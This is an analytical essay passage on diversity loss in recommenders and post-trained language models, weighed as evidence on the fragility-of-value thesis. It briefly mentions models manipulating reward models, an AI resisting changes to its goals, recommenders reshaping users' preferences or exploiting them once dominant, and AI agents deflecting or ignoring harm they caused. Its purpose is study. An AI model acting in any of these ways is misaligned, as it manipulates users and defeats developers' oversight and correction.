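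For comparison, answers to unrelated questions had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

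The metaphors for time are easier to interpret. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 other, more recent models. But time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell how much narrower the models' answers are than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

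This kind of narrowing affects people differently from a repetitive feed. Someone who asks for one metaphor gets only one, however varied the model's other answers might have been. But if a thousand people send the same prompt, about 900 of them get a river metaphor. The main effect is therefore higher user similarity, as with the chart that gave everyone in a demographic group the same ten podcasts. Personal details in the prompt could make the answers more varied.

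Reward models may also reduce diversity by giving different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer in a sample and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators are also biased, favouring more typical answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. In the three-answer example, either problem could produce the 0.05 gap between the river and the thief, and with a weak penalty the model would then almost always give the higher-scoring answer.

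### Bringing variety back

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models and 12 topics. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the effective number of dimensions along which all the models' answers varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether the answers were as good as those to the original prompts.

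Changing the sampling method helped less. Jiang and colleagues used min-p sampling, which permits more or fewer words depending on the model's confidence. They found fewer near-identical answers, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence against sampling methods in general, because human ratings from min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity.

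When Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning that Think writes before its final answer, its accuracy fell on hard tasks and its answers generally became no more varied. They concluded that developers cannot solve the problem only by changing how the model generates answers. The rewordings show that users can still reach some of the less common answers, but provide little evidence of new ideas.

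Developers can also change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues give every answer above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly offsets its lower starting probability. With a threshold of 0.90, the river, thief and weaver would end up equally likely, whatever the value of β. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this bonus produced both numbers about equally often.

On creative questions, one version of their method raised the average number of distinct answers to 4.62, compared with 3.96 under a standard method and 4.01 before training. Its answers also scored higher on a separate reward model. However, the average difference in meaning between answers was the same as under the standard method and lower than in the original model, so whether diversity recovered depended on how it was measured.

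*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. The three metaphors would then get 35%, 33% and 32%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a family of objectives with a continuous setting that developers can adjust to trade precision against diversity.

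Post-training doesn't always narrow a model too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models produce more varied outputs than the data they should match, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

### The shape of the loss

In the three-answer formula, diversity falls smoothly as the penalty weakens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward also declines smoothly. But the stages of Olmo's training differed in data and method as well as in optimisation pressure, so they don't show how diversity in a real model changes when only the pressure increases.

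The Olmo results suggest that diversity levels off. Think lost most of its diversity in the first stage and changed little afterwards, and Instruct reached a similar level in a different way. Concentration also levelled off in the simulations of Amazon shoppers. But the language models levelled off at low diversity. Across all tasks, 16 answers from the finished models contained the equivalent of about 1.8 dissimilar ones, down from 3.4 originally, on a measure whose minimum is 1.

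The fall of roughly two-thirds in average difference in meaning can't be compared directly with the 11.51% lower entropy among Spotify's podcast listeners, because the measures are not equivalent. The podcast test also only briefly changed what people consumed, whereas post-training changes the system that writes every answer.

None of these experiments found a sudden collapse in overall value. Quality usually rose as diversity fell, and any decline in the gold reward was gradual. But most of the quality measures score answers one at a time, so they would not detect a loss that appears only when many people receive similar answers.

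Gao and colleagues found smooth curves, but they cite a study in which Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes, or phase transitions, in some reinforcement learning environments. They also warn that their own curves may no longer hold if models become able to deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they tested were too weak to do.

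## What limits the damage in recommenders, and whether the limits would hold for advanced AI

Researchers have measured partial and mostly gradual losses in recommenders, far from the near-total loss that the fragility thesis predicts. Several limits help to explain the difference: people have other ways to find things, their tastes differ, they can leave, designers can change the objective, and the optimisation is weak. A very capable AI might remove some of these limits.

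### Recommenders as an alignment problem

Some researchers treat recommenders as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system act on the values of the people it serves. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) defines the recommender version as matching recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the formal model in which optimisation pushes attributes left out of the objective to their lowest possible values.

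Vendrov and Nixon, who joined the paper as co-authors in its 2021 version, argue in an online essay that aligning recommenders is good practice for aligning much more capable AI. Recommenders collect feedback from millions of people, and governments and companies constantly try to manipulate them, so researchers can learn quickly whether a method works. They guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%.

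Their estimate of the direct harm is just as rough. They put the use of large platforms at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time per year, and assumed, without any measurement, that better-aligned systems would improve that time by 1%. The result is an estimated loss of a million healthy years of life annually.

The essay originally listed addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation among the side effects of recommenders. In October 2021, after a reader objected, Vendrov and Nixon added that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

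Other researchers are also cautious. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for these phenomena mixed and note that almost every paper seems to define them differently. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect, though such experiments are too short to rule out slower harm.

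### Search, friends and rival services

A recommender can reduce variety only in the part of consumption it controls. Suppose a listener's own choices spread evenly over ten genres, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a recommender offers only one of them. If half of all plays come from recommendations, entropy falls to 2.42 bits, a loss of 27%. If 95% do, it falls to 0.41 bits, a loss of 88%. Search, friends and rival services preserve some variety, but less as the recommender's share grows.

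In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) used a toy society to study competition between recommenders. Its members repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their contacts, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Members tend to copy successful contacts. When a contact cheats, they look for a new one, which the recommender chooses.

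Carvalho trained some "aligned" recommenders to maximise the final number of cooperators, and others to maximise engagement, measured as the number of times people replaced a contact. These aims conflict because people surrounded by cooperators stop looking for new contacts. Engagement maximisers generally produced much less cooperation, but in networks of 30 people, the best one left about half the population cooperating.

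In a further test with 1,000 people, users could switch recommenders by copying more successful contacts. Training at that size took too much computing power, so simple rules replaced the trained systems. The aligned rule recommended random cooperators, and the engagement rule recommended random people. People without a recommender searched among the contacts of the person they wanted to replace.

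| Starting population | Final share of cooperators | Final share using the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| All search locally | 0% | – |
| All use the engagement rule | 6% | – |
| All use the aligned rule | 52% | – |
| 90% search locally, 10% use the engagement rule | 0% | 7% |
| 90% search locally, 10% use the aligned rule | 36% | 57% |
| 90% use the engagement rule, 10% use the aligned rule | 47% | 56% |

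Competition helped the aligned rule spread and kept the engagement rule from replacing local search. But a rule that recommends people at random is weak competition, and a trained engagement maximiser might have won more users. Carvalho also warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which a recommender serves people well until it dominates, then exploits them once it is hard to leave.

The floor could hold for advanced AI if people kept several independent ways of getting what they want. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace argues that people owe most of their power to the shared knowledge and cooperation of whole societies. An AI somewhat smarter than one person would therefore not automatically outdo everyone else combined.

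A far more capable AI might become the search engine, the adviser and the supplier at once. Rival AIs would help only if at least one provided what the others left out. Systems trained in similar ways may all leave out the same thing, and language models from different companies already give rather similar answers to open-ended questions.

### Differences in taste

Better prediction spread viewing over more titles at Netflix because viewers want different things. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) argues that a single algorithm serving people with different preferences will be misaligned with some of them, whereas perfect personalisation could give each person an algorithm that matches their preferences. An AI that learned everyone's wishes and acted on them would preserve the differences between people, even if variety was not one of its goals.

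This limit mainly protects aggregate diversity, since each person could still receive a narrow selection. It also works only if the AI's objective depends on what people want. In Yudkowsky's boredom example, the AI follows its own standard, so differences in human taste don't affect the outcome.

A strong optimiser might also make tastes less varied. For Steck's imaginary viewer, always predicting romance was right 70% of the time. If a system could change the viewer's taste so that they chose romance 95% of the time, its accuracy would rise to 95%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that social media algorithms already do something like this, changing people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable.

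In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum user zdgroff (2021) accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could change preferences but doubts that current ones do, because changing people is hard and a system gains far more by showing them what they already like. One reader replied with a simpler explanation, that the algorithm shows people extreme content because they click on it. Another noted that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications, which could in theory reward changing users' preferences. Nobody in the discussion produced direct evidence that recommenders were changing preferences.

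Greater capability could thus strengthen this protection by improving predictions, or weaken it by making people easier to predict. Even accurate predictions may not serve people's values. In the study of X users' values, the feed drifted further from what users said they cared about as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour (Stanford, 2026).

### Users who leave

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard models of a learning recommender assume that its choices affect its rewards but not how long people keep using it. In the paper's model, dissatisfied users may leave and never return.

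Suppose a repetitive feed gets 10 clicks per visit, and each visit has a 5% chance of being the user's last. The user makes 20 visits on average and clicks 200 times. A varied feed gets only 9 clicks per visit, but the chance of leaving is 4%, so the user makes 25 visits on average and clicks 225 times. A system that maximised total clicks would choose the varied feed, even though its objective doesn't include variety.

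Creators can leave too. In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), a short-sighted algorithm always matches users with their favourite creators. Creators with too few viewers quit, their fans get worse matches, and some of those fans quit as well. An algorithm that accounts for departures in advance can avoid this cascade.

But the risk that users will leave limits only the harms they would leave over. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users responded strongly to the ranking, but in favour of the engagement-based feed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. They blame the assumption that what users do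 reveals what they want, under which someone who can't stop scrolling would count as satisfied.

Companies that sell advanced AI will also lose money if customers leave, so the same pressure could restrain them. But it may act too slowly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that AI can help people immediately while gradually harming their thinking and relationships, and that continued use is therefore an inadequate measure of success.

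The pressure disappears if people can't leave. In the example, if neither feed drove anyone away, the repetitive one would get 10 clicks per visit and the other 9, so the repetitive one would always win. An AI that controlled its own resources would not need customers. Grace similarly argues that even very bad people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interest, but that incentives probably restrain a narrower range of values in more capable beings.

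### Designers who change the objective

According to Stray and colleagues, companies correct a recommender by noticing a problem, finding a way to measure it, usually with a model trained on human labels, and adjusting the ranking. Early systems, for example, rewarded headlines that attracted clicks, so companies began to count how long readers stayed on the page and later trained models to recognise clickbait. To improve diversity, a Dutch media group similarly changed its news recommender to increase the share of articles recommended to at least one reader.

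Platforms also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used survey answers about individual items to train their models. But the models predict those answers poorly. At one platform, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2. Users rarely make corrections themselves. In Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, people who ran recommenders said that only 1% or 2% of users ever adjusted a control.

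Past corrections to recommenders make the evidence about their effects harder to interpret. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* suggests that recommenders' effect on polarisation may look small either because they never caused much or because companies have counteracted it. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%. The ordinary ranking it replaced already included measures of quality, so the comparison does not show what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

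Stray and colleagues criticise this way of working because designers usually respond only after a problem has become widespread, and they address the problems most visible to them. A correction can take months or years and can cause a new problem. For example, optimising for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

If advanced AI gains influence slowly, its developers may have time for many such corrections. They would have little chance to make them if the AI acted faster than they could measure its effects, or resisted changes to its goals. Developers may also delegate the work to other AIs. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) asked teams of AI agents to build a news recommender that attracted many views while keeping misinformation to at most 5% of 50 recommended articles. In the experiment's invented viewing data, 72% of the 50 most-viewed articles were misinformation.

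No list could meet both goals. The researchers recorded whether any agent tested the finished system and discovered the harm, and then whether the agents tried to fix it, deflected it, rationalised it or ignored it. Human designers who find an omission may also be unwilling to give up views to correct it.

### A fixed catalogue and a small part of life

Recommenders mostly choose among existing items, and people spend most of their time doing other things. Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of 2.4 billion hours a day comes to about 19 minutes per person worldwide, or 1.3% of the day. Heavy users spend far longer, but they still eat, work and talk to people outside the feed.

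Platforms also struggle to optimise for their own goals. A ranking formula may have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to choose the weights to maximise long-term retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations, and data from ordinary use can't reliably separate the effect of the weights from differences between users. A platform that can't fully maximise its objective may preserve some variety by accident.

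This limit is already weakening, because a system that can make new items can recommend something worse than anything in the existing catalogue. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) examines recommenders that use generative models, which can produce text as well as select it. Their output may contain invented claims, or reflect assumptions from the model's training that conflict with the designer's instructions. A more powerful AI could also change things that people encounter outside any app.

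Optimisation might stay limited if most AI systems have short-term goals. Grace notes that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game acquiring resources for better chess in future. If customers mainly want AI for short-term tasks, companies may have little incentive to build systems with goals for the whole future. But some developers could still build them, and long-term goals might emerge in training without anyone intending it.

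### Two interpretations of a small loss

One interpretation is that the small losses in recommenders are evidence against the fragility of value. Companies have spent decades optimising these systems, with thousands of engineers and more than a billion users, while leaving out something people care about, and the omission alone has not caused a disaster. Some of the limits, such as competition, differences in taste and the freedom to leave, are ordinary features of society that nobody had to design, so some of them may also restrain AI. Grace says that how closely an AI's values must match ours is a quantitative question, and that nobody knows the answer. On this view, recommenders provide one of the few real measurements of how much a mismatch matters.

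The other interpretation is that the thesis has not been tested, because recommenders don't meet its premises. Yudkowsky's argument requires extreme optimisation, control of nearly everything and no later correction, whereas a recommender optimises weakly, controls a small part of life and is corrected regularly. In those conditions, the thesis would predict a small loss.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how far each interpretation is correct. Suppose someone considers three views equally likely, then learns that the loss in recommenders is small.

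| View | Initial probability | Chance of a small loss if the view is true | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are ruinous even under moderate optimisation | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Omissions are ruinous only under extreme optimisation | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| Omissions are rarely ruinous | 33% | 95% | 45% |

The total probability that value is fragile, in either the moderate or the extreme sense, falls from 67% to 55%, so the evidence counts against fragility in general. But the person still considers it just as likely that omissions are ruinous under extreme optimisation as that they are rarely ruinous, because the result was equally likely under both views. We therefore learn little about Yudkowsky's actual claim from this evidence, and much more about the looser belief that any optimiser with a missing value will do enormous damage.

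If the thesis applies only under extreme conditions, its defenders have to show that advanced AI will meet them. Suppose extreme optimisation has a 70% chance, near-total control has a 70% chance given extreme optimisation, and a lack of correction has a 70% chance given both. The chance of all three is then only 34%. That would still be alarming, but the examples of boredom and repetition cannot by themselves support such a forecast about AI development.

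### What result would have counted against the thesis

Researchers could use recommenders to test some of the premises separately, including the premise that nothing else can make up for the loss of variety. If people spent years with extremely repetitive feeds and few other sources of variety, then said after careful reflection that they had lost nothing, variety would seem replaceable and the boredom example would be less convincing. Stray and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, which is to show people a summary of their past month's recommendations, give them time to think, and ask how well it matches their goals. Most live tests of diversity have measured clicks and return visits instead.

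Engineers could also test how the loss of diversity changes as optimisation gets stronger. They could remove every diversity rule, keep improving the model's predictions and track individual diversity over several years. If individual diversity levelled off well above zero, even among people who relied entirely on the recommender, that would be evidence against the claim that optimisers reduce omitted dimensions to very low levels. The Netflix experiment offers a little evidence of this kind, but mainly for aggregate diversity.

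Even that result would not show what happens under extreme optimisation. In the four-attribute example, the geometric mean fell to zero only in the last 1% of improvement in the proxy. Diversity could likewise stay fairly high over the whole range that recommenders can reach and still collapse beyond it.

No recommender meets all the conditions of the full thesis, so no recommender result could refute or confirm it. But anyone who would have treated a collapse of diversity on some platform as support for the thesis should accept that the absence of such a collapse is at least weak evidence against it.

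### Omissions that nobody has noticed

Diversity was a relatively easy omission to correct. Researchers had identified the omission by the early 2000s, could measure diversity with short formulas, and could restore some of it by re-ranking a list. But deciding how much diversity is enough has been difficult. The Partnership on AI account mentions a study of local news in which four outlets supplied 85 of the 100 top-five articles in a Des Moines feed. The study called for more variety but did not say how many outlets would be acceptable.

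An advanced AI's objective might leave out something that nobody has identified or knows how to measure. Designers could not then follow the procedure that Stray and colleagues describe, because it begins with noticing the problem. Some of the other limits could still work. People can leave a service that makes their lives worse even if they can't explain why, and their friends can suggest things that the service never would.

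The evidence from recommenders is also biased towards omissions that researchers can measure. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that ranking systems learn from observable behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, which systematically diverges from what people value. Researchers rely on much of the same data, so a dimension that leaves no trace in it could have declined substantially without any experiment detecting the change. The small measured loss of diversity may therefore not be typical of omissions in general.

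Grace's comparison with faces suggests that learning from examples could reduce the problem, because an AI may acquire values its developers would never have thought to list. Developers would still need to check whether anything was missing, but they can test only for values they have thought of.

Vendrov and Nixon worry that success with recommenders could create false confidence. People who come to trust recommenders after designers fix every known fault may give more power to AI systems built with the same methods. Those methods might stop working once the systems become capable enough.
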